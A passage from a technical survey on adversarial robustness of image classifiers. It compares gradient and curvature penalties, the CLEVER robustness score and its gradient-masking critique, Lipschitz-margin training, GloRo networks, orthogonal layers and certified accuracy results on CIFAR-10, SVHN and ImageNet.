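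GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest loss gradients of all the methods, and Kanai and colleagues say this is why the two methods resist PGD. Their margins were close to zero, so saturation cannot have made the gradients small. The size of the gradient also cannot fully explain the resistance, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The direction probably matters more. When the ten class probabilities are nearly equal, a step along the loss gradient raises the average logit of the other classes relative to that of the true class, but it may do little to close the gap between the true class and its nearest competitor.

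Results from the other attacks support this reading. Kanai and colleagues take GAIRAT's low accuracy under SPSA, which uses no gradients, as a sign of obfuscated gradients. But PGD on the logit difference, which does use gradients, lowered GAIRAT's accuracy further than SPSA did, to 40.0%. The margin's gradients were therefore informative, and the attack that failed was following the gradient of the wrong function.

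MMA is a different case. Its accuracy was about 51% under both versions of PGD and fell further only under AutoAttack. It also had the largest gradient norms.

To combine margins and gradients, Kanai and colleagues counted the images whose margin is no larger than

$$\epsilon\,\big(\max_k \|\nabla a_k\|_1 + \|\nabla a_y\|_1\big)$$

Methods with many such images in the test set had low accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, SOVR had fewer of these images than adversarial training because it enlarged the margins without enlarging the gradients. The count uses only the gradient at each image, so it ranks networks but doesn't prove anything about an individual network.

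The margin alone ranks the methods less well. On SVHN, EWAT had a larger average margin than SOVR (9.3 against 7.6) but was slightly less accurate under AutoAttack (47.6% against 48.5%). MAIL's margin there was less than a third of GAIRAT's, but its accuracy was higher.

### Penalising curvature and nonlinearity

Two methods from 2019 act on the part of the bound that a gradient penalty leaves out. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, compare the loss gradient at the image with the gradient a short step away:

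$$\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x + hz) - \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $z$ is a direction based on the sign of the gradient, and $h$ is the step length. The penalty is large when the slopes change quickly in that direction. In the cosine example, the slope grows from zero to 22 over a distance of 0.05, so a second gradient taken there would be large even though the first is zero. For a ReLU network, the second gradient can be taken beyond a kink. Reducing curvature helps only up to a point, because even a perfectly linear margin with a value of 2 and a gradient norm of 4 has a radius of only 0.5.

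Qin, Martens and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, search the whole allowed region for the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst:

$$\gamma(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \big|\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{L}(x) - \langle \delta, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\rangle\big|$$

One method trains the classifier to keep two quantities small: the linear part of the change in the loss when the image is perturbed, and $\gamma$, which bounds the difference between the actual change and that linear part. It does this by adding $\gamma$ and a penalty on the linear part to the training loss. By the triangle inequality, the loss cannot change by more than the size of the linear part plus $\gamma$. If both are small for every allowed perturbation, an attack can increase the loss only slightly.

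Searching the region also helps with saturation. In the example with a margin of 20 and a slope of 40, moving 0.6 towards the boundary raises the loss from nearly zero to 4.0, while the linear approximation predicts almost no change because the gradient at the image is negligible. The error $\gamma$ is therefore about 4. A curvature penalty with a step of 0.1 would miss this, because the loss gradient at that distance is still below 0.00001. However, the search requires a short attack at every training step and, like any attack, can miss the worst point.

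Gomes tested one curvature-regularised network and three trained with a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of the gradients of all the logits at the image. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty, strength 0.1 | 77.5 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, strength 0.5 | 71.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
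| Jacobian penalty, strength 1 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Curvature penalty | 77.5 | 40.5 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |

At the same accuracy on unaltered images, the network trained with the curvature penalty had 33.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 4.0% for the one trained with the weakest Jacobian penalty. The Jacobian networks had nearly the same accuracy under PGD as under AutoAttack, so PGD was not missing many adversarial images that AutoAttack found, and the networks had little robustness. The curvature network came from a published defence, and its training may have differed in ways other than the penalty. Its lead over the adversarially trained network is weak evidence that the penalty works better than adversarial training, because Liu and Chan's adversarially trained ResNet-18 did far better than both.

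In Croce and Hein's tests with AutoAttack at the same limit, a curvature-regularised network had 38.50% accuracy, Mądry and colleagues' network had 44.04%, and a network trained for local linearity had 52.84%. The networks differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues reported 47% accuracy at 4/255 under a strong white-box attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later obtained 51.58% under AutoAttack with a newer network and a plain gradient penalty. Both results suggest that controlling the loss around the image can work at scale, whether through an explicit term or through smoother activations.

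### Estimating the largest gradient by sampling

The exact guarantee requires the largest norm of the margin gradient in a ball. Weng and colleagues proposed a score called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which uses an estimate of this maximum. The method samples batches of random points in the ball, computes the margin gradient at each point and keeps the largest norm from each batch. It then fits a reversed Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, and uses the fitted limit as the estimate. The score is the smaller of the ball's radius and the margin divided by this estimate.

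In their later paper they used the same approach for the second-order bound, sampling the norm of the Hessian instead. They tested both scores on a seven-layer CIFAR network with tanh activations, which have the second derivatives the bound requires. Each score needed 20,000 samples, drawn in 100 batches of 200 points. The table compares the average l2 scores with the average perturbation the C&W attack needed.

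| Target class | First-order score | Second-order score | C&W perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.101 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.264 |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.310 |

The second-order score was larger than the other score for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was a random class. Its weakness is that it assumes the curvature along the entire path equals the greatest curvature in the ball. Both scores are well below the distances the attack found, as lower bounds should be, but this does not prove that they are lower bounds.

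Goodfellow (2018) raised this objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, writing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an undefended network to round each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The rounding barely changes the image, and the network remains as vulnerable as before. But a staircase function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the network a high robustness score.

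The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. The function then meets the theory's conditions, but random samples still miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. For an image with thousands of pixel values, the ramps must be extremely narrow, because a sample detects a ramp if even one of its values falls on it. He added that numerical rounding can cause the same failure without any staircase, for instance when hidden units saturate and their gradients round to zero. The CLEVER score does not indicate when this has happened.

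Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for people who can inspect the network. If these people know that the network contains a staircase, they can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues that applies the rounding when computing the logits but ignores it when computing the gradient. Weng and colleagues also pointed out that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids softmax saturation, and that its random samples are likely to reach beyond a small region of masked gradients.

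A test of the reply used a 121-layer ImageNet network, 100 images and two transformations that block gradients. The average score for the runner-up class fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with each colour value reduced to three bits, and to 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer inflated the score.

This answers the staircase example but not the general objection. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates if its user knows what is blocking the gradients and can remove it. His concern was unnoticed masking, including masking that a network develops during training. Using logits does not help with saturated units in the hidden layers either.

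BPDA also does not make the score a lower bound for the network with rounding. Rounding a colour value down to three bits turns 31 into 0 but leaves 32 unchanged, so a perturbation of 1/255 can change what the network receives by 32/255. BPDA treats that change as only 1/255.

Sampling can miss steep regions even when nothing blocks the gradients. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random point in a ball of radius 0.5 typically lies only about 0.009 from the centre along any given direction. For the cosine margin above, the largest slope among 20,000 such points would be about 18, although the slope reaches 31 within the ball. Dividing the margin by 18 gives a radius of 0.11, larger than the true distance of 0.1. The fitted distribution can correct for this only if the sampled maxima show how much steeper the margin becomes.

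Finlay and Oberman, who used a similar statistical fit for their own bounds, called the results a heuristic measure of robustness. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) still describes CLEVER less carefully, as an estimate of a "certified perturbation radius". A certified radius requires a proved upper limit on the margin gradient throughout the ball, which sampling cannot provide.

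## Can the bound be enforced over the whole neighbourhood?

A guaranteed upper limit on the slope can be computed from a network's weights, but not from sampled gradients. Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, and the product of these factors limits the slope of every logit margin at every possible image. Dividing the margin by this limit gives a certified radius. For an ordinary network the limit is far too high to be useful, so training has to lower it relative to the margins.

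### A slope limit from the weights

The gradient of the margin over class $j$ is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of all the logits' slopes. With $e_k$ for the list that has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere,

$$\nabla m_j(x) = J(x)^\top (e_y - e_j)$$

The list $e_y - e_j$ has an l2 norm of √2. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an l2 length, so

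$$\|\nabla m_j(x)\|_2 \le \sqrt{2}\,\|J(x)\|_2 \le \sqrt{2}\,L$$

where $L$ is the network's global Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its list of logits can change anywhere. The factor √2 covers the case in which the true logit falls and the competing logit rises by the same amount.

If the network alternates weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_K$ with activation functions, the chain rule gives

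$$J(x) = W_K D_{K-1} W_{K-1} \cdots D_1 W_1$$

Each $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of one layer's activations at that image. For ReLU, tanh and softplus these slopes never exceed one in absolute value, which makes the activations "1-Lipschitz". The $D$ matrices then stretch nothing, and

$$L \le \prod_{k=1}^{K} \|W_k\|_2$$

The idea dates back to the discovery of adversarial examples. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recall that Szegedy and colleagues computed such layer bounds, found them very large and offered this as a first explanation of why adversarial examples exist.

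The certified radius is the smallest margin divided by $\sqrt{2}L$. Unlike Hein and Andriushchenko's Theorem 2.1, this does not require choosing a ball, because the slope limit holds everywhere. One run of the network gives the margin, and $L$ is the same for every image. The guarantee is only that the prediction will not change within this radius, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, a confident but wrong prediction is certified too.

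### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, built this certificate into the loss. To certify a radius $c$, every margin must be at least $\sqrt{2}cL$. Their method therefore adds $\sqrt{2}cL$ to every competing logit and then applies the usual cross-entropy, which becomes

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(m_j - \sqrt{2}cL)}\Big)$$

The network now has to classify the image correctly even when each incorrect class gets the largest advantage that a perturbation of size $c$ could give it.

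The earlier three-class image has logits 5, 3 and 1 and margin gradients of norm 4 and 16. A gradient of norm 16 requires $L$ to be at least 11.3. If the weights give $L = 12$ and $c = 0.5$, the added amount is 8.49, the logits become 5, 11.49 and 9.49, and the loss rises from 0.14 to 6.61. The certified radius is 2/16.97, or 0.12, which is less than half the first-order estimate of 0.25. If training lowered $L$ to 2 without changing the logits at this image, the added amount would be 1.41, the loss 0.49 and the certified radius 0.71.

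The method has to compute $L$ at every training step and differentiate it with respect to the weights. Tsuzuku and colleagues use power iteration, which repeatedly applies a layer and its transpose to a random vector, turning it towards the direction that the layer stretches most. The weights change little between training steps, so one iteration per step is enough if each step starts from the previous step's vector. This takes about as much computation as one extra image in the batch.

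Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, but a certificate requires an upper bound. After training, one can compute the norm exactly by singular value decomposition, which is slower, or add an error bound to the power iteration estimate. The error bound is guaranteed to hold for a single random start with a probability of only about 20%, but the probability that it fails for all of 128 starts is below $10^{-12}$.

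Real networks also contain more than a chain of matrices. If a network adds the outputs of two branches with Lipschitz constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, as residual networks do, the constant of the result is at most $L_1 + L_2$. If it concatenates them, the constant is at most $\sqrt{L_1^2 + L_2^2}$. At test time, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed factor, so Tsuzuku and colleagues merge it with the preceding convolution and bound the two together.

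The factor $\sqrt{2}L$ is wasteful when two logits share most of their slope. A second version of the condition uses the rows $w_k$ of the last layer and the Lipschitz constant $L_{\text{sub}}$ of everything before it:

$$m_j \ge c\,L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_y - w_j\|_2$$

In the earlier two-pixel example, with logit slopes (10, 0) and (9, 1) and a margin of 2, the first version certifies a radius of 0.105, while the second certifies 1.41, the exact distance to the decision boundary. Tsuzuku and colleagues used the second version in their experiments.

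### Why rescaling no longer lowers the loss

Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both the margins and $L$ by ten. The difference $m_j - \sqrt{2}cL$ is therefore also multiplied by ten and keeps its sign, so an image that lacks a certificate at radius $c$ still lacks one. The table shows this for the three-class image at $c = 0.5$.

| Logits | $L$ | Ordinary cross-entropy | Loss with added terms | Certified radius |
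|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 12 | 0.14 | 6.61 | 0.12 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 120 | 0.000000002 | 64.85 | 0.12 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.91 | 1.50 | 0.12 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

The tenfold increase in the logits lowers ordinary cross-entropy but greatly raises the new loss. The new loss can fall below $\log 2$, about 0.69, only if every exponential in the sum is below one, which means every margin exceeds $\sqrt{2}cL$. If $L$ is a true upper limit, a loss below 0.69 therefore proves that the image has a certified radius larger than $c$. Rescaling the logits cannot achieve this for the first network in the table.

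The third row shows that shrinking the logits does lower the loss of an uncertified image. With all logits at zero, the loss would be $\log 3$, or 1.10. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that when $c$ is very large, the best network is constant, which makes it perfectly stable but useless as a classifier.

The practical version weakens this incentive to shrink the logits. It multiplies the added amount by a fraction between 0 and 1. When the image is correctly classified but its smallest margin falls short of the target, the fraction is that margin divided by $\sqrt{2}cL$. The runner-up then ties with the true class, and the loss in the example is 0.76 instead of 6.61. The weight update treats the fraction as a constant. Rescaling the logits leaves the tie in place, so the runner-up's term no longer pushes them to shrink. Lowering $L$ relative to the margins still reduces the loss. For a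 misclassified image, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy. Training starts with a small $c$ and raises it over the first five epochs.

A network can escape in a similar way through batch normalisation. Parseval networks, which keep weight matrices close to orthogonal, and spectral norm regularisation, which penalises large spectral norms, constrain only the weights, so a batch normalisation layer can scale the activations back up. Lipschitz-margin training prevents this by including that layer in $L$.

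### How loose the product of norms is

Two layers rarely stretch the same direction. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such alternating layers, the bound grows to 1,024 while the true constant remains 1.

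Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this looseness on an MNIST network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They compared the bound with the steepest gradients they could find by sampling, and compared the radii derived from the bound with the sizes of the perturbations DeepFool found.

| Ratio | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the slope to the steepest gradient found near any image | 39.9 | 1.42 |
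| Steepest near any image to steepest near the same image | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| DeepFool's distance to the margin divided by the local slope | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, the three ratios multiply to about 80, so a guarantee covers only about an eightieth of the distance at which the attack succeeds. Nearly all of that gap comes from the product of norms. Sampling can miss steep gradients, so 39.9 probably overstates how loose the bound is, but it is still far larger than 1.42. Training against the bound made it much tighter.

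The median certified l2 radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation of 0.97 that DeepFool used to fool the ordinary network. This comparison does not depend on the sampled gradients.

On a 16-layer residual network for SVHN, the gains were much smaller. With $c = 0.01$, the median certified radius was above 0.029, and accuracy on unaltered images was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% for weight decay. Under a C&W attack with 100 iterations and no restarts, accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.5 was 55.1%, compared with 21.0% for weight decay. Without restarts the attack may have been weak, so the gap between 0.029 and 0.5 may not be due only to a loose bound. When Tsuzuku and colleagues raised $c$ to 0.1 and replaced some of the convolutions, the median radius rose above 0.08 and accuracy fell to 86%.

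### An extra output for "not certified"

Leino and colleagues turned the same condition into an additional class in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). Their GloRo networks have one output more than there are classes. Its value is the highest score that any class other than the predicted one could reach, relative to the predicted class, under a perturbation of size $\epsilon$:

$$a_\perp = \max_{j \neq \hat y}\,\big(a_j + \epsilon L_j\big)$$

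Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $L_j$ is an upper limit on the slope of $a_{\hat y} - a_j$. If $a_\perp$ is the largest output, the network marks its prediction as uncertified. Otherwise the prediction is stable within $\epsilon$.

With $\sqrt{2}L$ as the slope limit and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the three-class image with $L = 2$ has an extra output of 4.41. This is below the true logit of 5, so the network certifies its prediction. With $L = 12$, the extra output is 11.49 and the network abstains. Training applies cross-entropy to all the outputs and counts "not certified" as a wrong answer. Lipschitz-margin training raises each competing logit separately, while a GloRo network keeps the original logits and adds the largest raised one as the extra output.

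The certificate takes little time or memory to compute. On a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, the paper lists 0.4 seconds and 1.8 megabytes for GloRo, compared with 2,515.6 seconds and 1,437.5 megabytes for KW, a method that encloses the possible outputs in a convex shape.

### Layers that cannot stretch

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product of the layers' norms is at most one, and the certified l2 radius is the logit margin divided by √2. A larger margin then always gives a larger certified radius, so training only has to widen the margins, whereas a margin cap limits them.

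Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm makes it 1-Lipschitz, but can make the network too insensitive to its input. Matrices that preserve one direction and shrink the others lose some of the difference between images at every layer, which shrinks the margins. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve every length. The product of their norms is also an exact bound, since no layer stretches one direction more than another.

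Several constructions turn freely trainable numbers into an orthogonal matrix. One starts from a skew-symmetric matrix $A$, whose entries change sign when rows and columns trade places, and computes its matrix exponential

$$e^A = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}A^3 + \cdots$$

For a 2 × 2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries $-\theta$ and $\theta$, the matrix exponential is a rotation by $\theta$. The Cayley transform, which Luo and colleagues also describe, uses a matrix inverse instead of the exponential's infinite series. Both take a lot of computation when repeated for every layer at every step.

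*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains the orthogonal matrices directly. Each update multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, which is a slight rotation. Because the updates are small, the first two to four terms after $I$ in the exponential's power series usually approximate it well enough. The remaining errors accumulate, so at the end of each epoch the method uses a singular value decomposition to replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The certificate also depends on this correction. If each of twenty layers stretched lengths by 1%, the true Lipschitz constant could be 1.22 instead of 1, which would make the certified radii 22% too large.

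Convolutions need a different solution. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a filter acting on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the channel and may flip its sign. A filter that averages two neighbouring pixels, for instance, does not preserve distances, because it turns alternating 1s and −1s into zeros. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

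Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no such simple limit on its slope. The Swin transformer used in the ImageNet experiments with a loss-gradient penalty would therefore need a change of architecture to get this kind of certificate.

Even a 1-Lipschitz network can underestimate the distance to its decision boundary. Brau and colleagues explain this for two classes and a single score $F$ that is zero on the boundary. If the slope of $F$ never exceeds one, then $|F(x)|$ is at most the distance to the boundary. The two are equal if $F$ rises with a slope of exactly one along the shortest path from the boundary to the image. Some researchers train "signed distance classifiers" to make the certificate $|F(x)|$ nearly as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation.

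### Bounds for one neighbourhood

Hein and Andriushchenko computed the local bound in their theorem for networks with one hidden layer. A hidden unit with weights $u_r$ receives the input $\langle u_r, x \rangle$, which can change by at most $R\|u_r\|_2$ within a ball of radius $R$ around the image. The slope of the unit's activation therefore stays between its slopes at the smallest and largest inputs this allows.

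A bound on the gradient within a ball around the image can be tighter than a global bound. For example, if a unit has weights of norm 1, a softplus activation of sharpness 10 and an input of −1 at the image, its input stays below −0.7 in a ball of radius 0.3. Its slope there stays below 0.001, so it adds almost nothing to the margin gradient. A global bound must use a slope of 1 because some other image activates the unit. To bound the gradient over the ball, Hein and Andriushchenko write its squared norm as a sum over pairs of units, then use the highest possible slopes for pairs that increase the sum and the lowest for pairs that reduce it.

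Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantees were up to eight times as large as their global ones, so they concluded that global Lipschitz constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

The later results suggest a narrower conclusion, that a local bound is the better choice for a network that was not trained to have a small global bound. Hein and Andriushchenko computed global bounds for such networks as products of norms, so the factor of eight reflects both the looseness of the product and the real difference between the steepest slope anywhere and the steepest slope near the image. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' MNIST measurements, most of the looseness came from the product, and training reduced it. A local bound requires a separate calculation for each image, however, and for deeper networks Hein and Andriushchenko's technique has to follow almost every path through the layers.

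Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds the margin over a neighbourhood without bounding its gradient. It starts with the lowest and highest values each pixel can take under an l-infinity limit and computes the corresponding range for every unit, layer by layer. The lowest possible logit for the true class minus the highest possible competing logit is a lower bound on the margin, and training applies cross-entropy to these worst-case logits.

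The ranges don't capture how units vary together. Suppose the true logit equals a hidden value $h$ and the competing logit equals $h - 1$, with $h$ between 0 and 2. The margin is always 1, but the separate ranges, $[0, 2]$ and $[-1, 1]$, give a worst case of $0 - 1 = -1$. Bounding each logit's gradient separately causes the same looseness, which builds up from layer to layer.

### Certified accuracy

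Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

For l2 perturbations, networks with Lipschitz bounds long had at most 32 million parameters, and larger ones brought little improvement. Hu and colleagues report that such networks often underfit even CIFAR-100 and do markedly worse on ImageNet. They trained LipNeXt with one to two billion parameters and found that accuracy kept improving with size. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at an l2 radius of 1. They also report the best clean and certified accuracy to date among such methods on CIFAR-10. Randomised smoothing is an alternative for l2 perturbations. It takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of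 the image, so each prediction requires many runs of the network, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares several methods for l-infinity perturbations on CIFAR-10. Its proposed method, AD-CERT, trains a network to match an adversarially trained teacher on attacked images and adds the IBP loss. CC-DIST matches the teacher's internal features instead. SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz architecture.

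| CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean, trained for 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Clean, trained for 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

SortNet is clearly ahead at 8/255 but well behind at 2/255. None of these methods has a clean accuracy above 56% at 8/255.

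The adversarially trained teacher for 8/255 had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but Melis and colleagues list its certified accuracy as about zero. Their verifier, which combines bounds on the logits with a systematic search, failed to certify any of the first ten images within the limit of 1,000 seconds. This failure doesn't show that the teacher is fragile. The AD-CERT network had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. Its accuracy was about twenty points lower than its teacher's on clean images and about five points lower under AutoAttack.

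### Why l2 bounds say little about l-infinity perturbations

Spectral norms are based on l2 distance. An l-infinity perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can have an l2 size of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ for an image with $d$ values. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply their l2 slope limit by $\sqrt{d}$ to cover l-infinity perturbations in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. The certified radius shrinks by the same factor.

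| Images | Values per image | Certified l2 radius | Implied l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.02 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 1 | 0.66/255 |

The MNIST figure is the median from Lipschitz-margin training. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that Kolter and Wong had certified an l-infinity radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of images with the same network, but with far more computation. On ImageNet, an l2 radius of 1 does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same when every colour value changes by 1/255. Guaranteeing this for changes of up to 4/255, the usual limit, would take an l2 radius of about 6.1.

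A bound designed for l-infinity distances avoids the factor $\sqrt{d}$. If both the pixels and the logits use the l-infinity norm, Brau and colleagues' general formula gives a radius of the margin divided by $2L$, with $L$ measured in that norm. SortNet and IBP both work with l-infinity distances. At 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 model in the 2024 RobustBench ranking reaches 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, and even SortNet's certified accuracy is 31 points lower. The RobustBench model was also trained on far more data, so not all of the gap can be attributed to certification.
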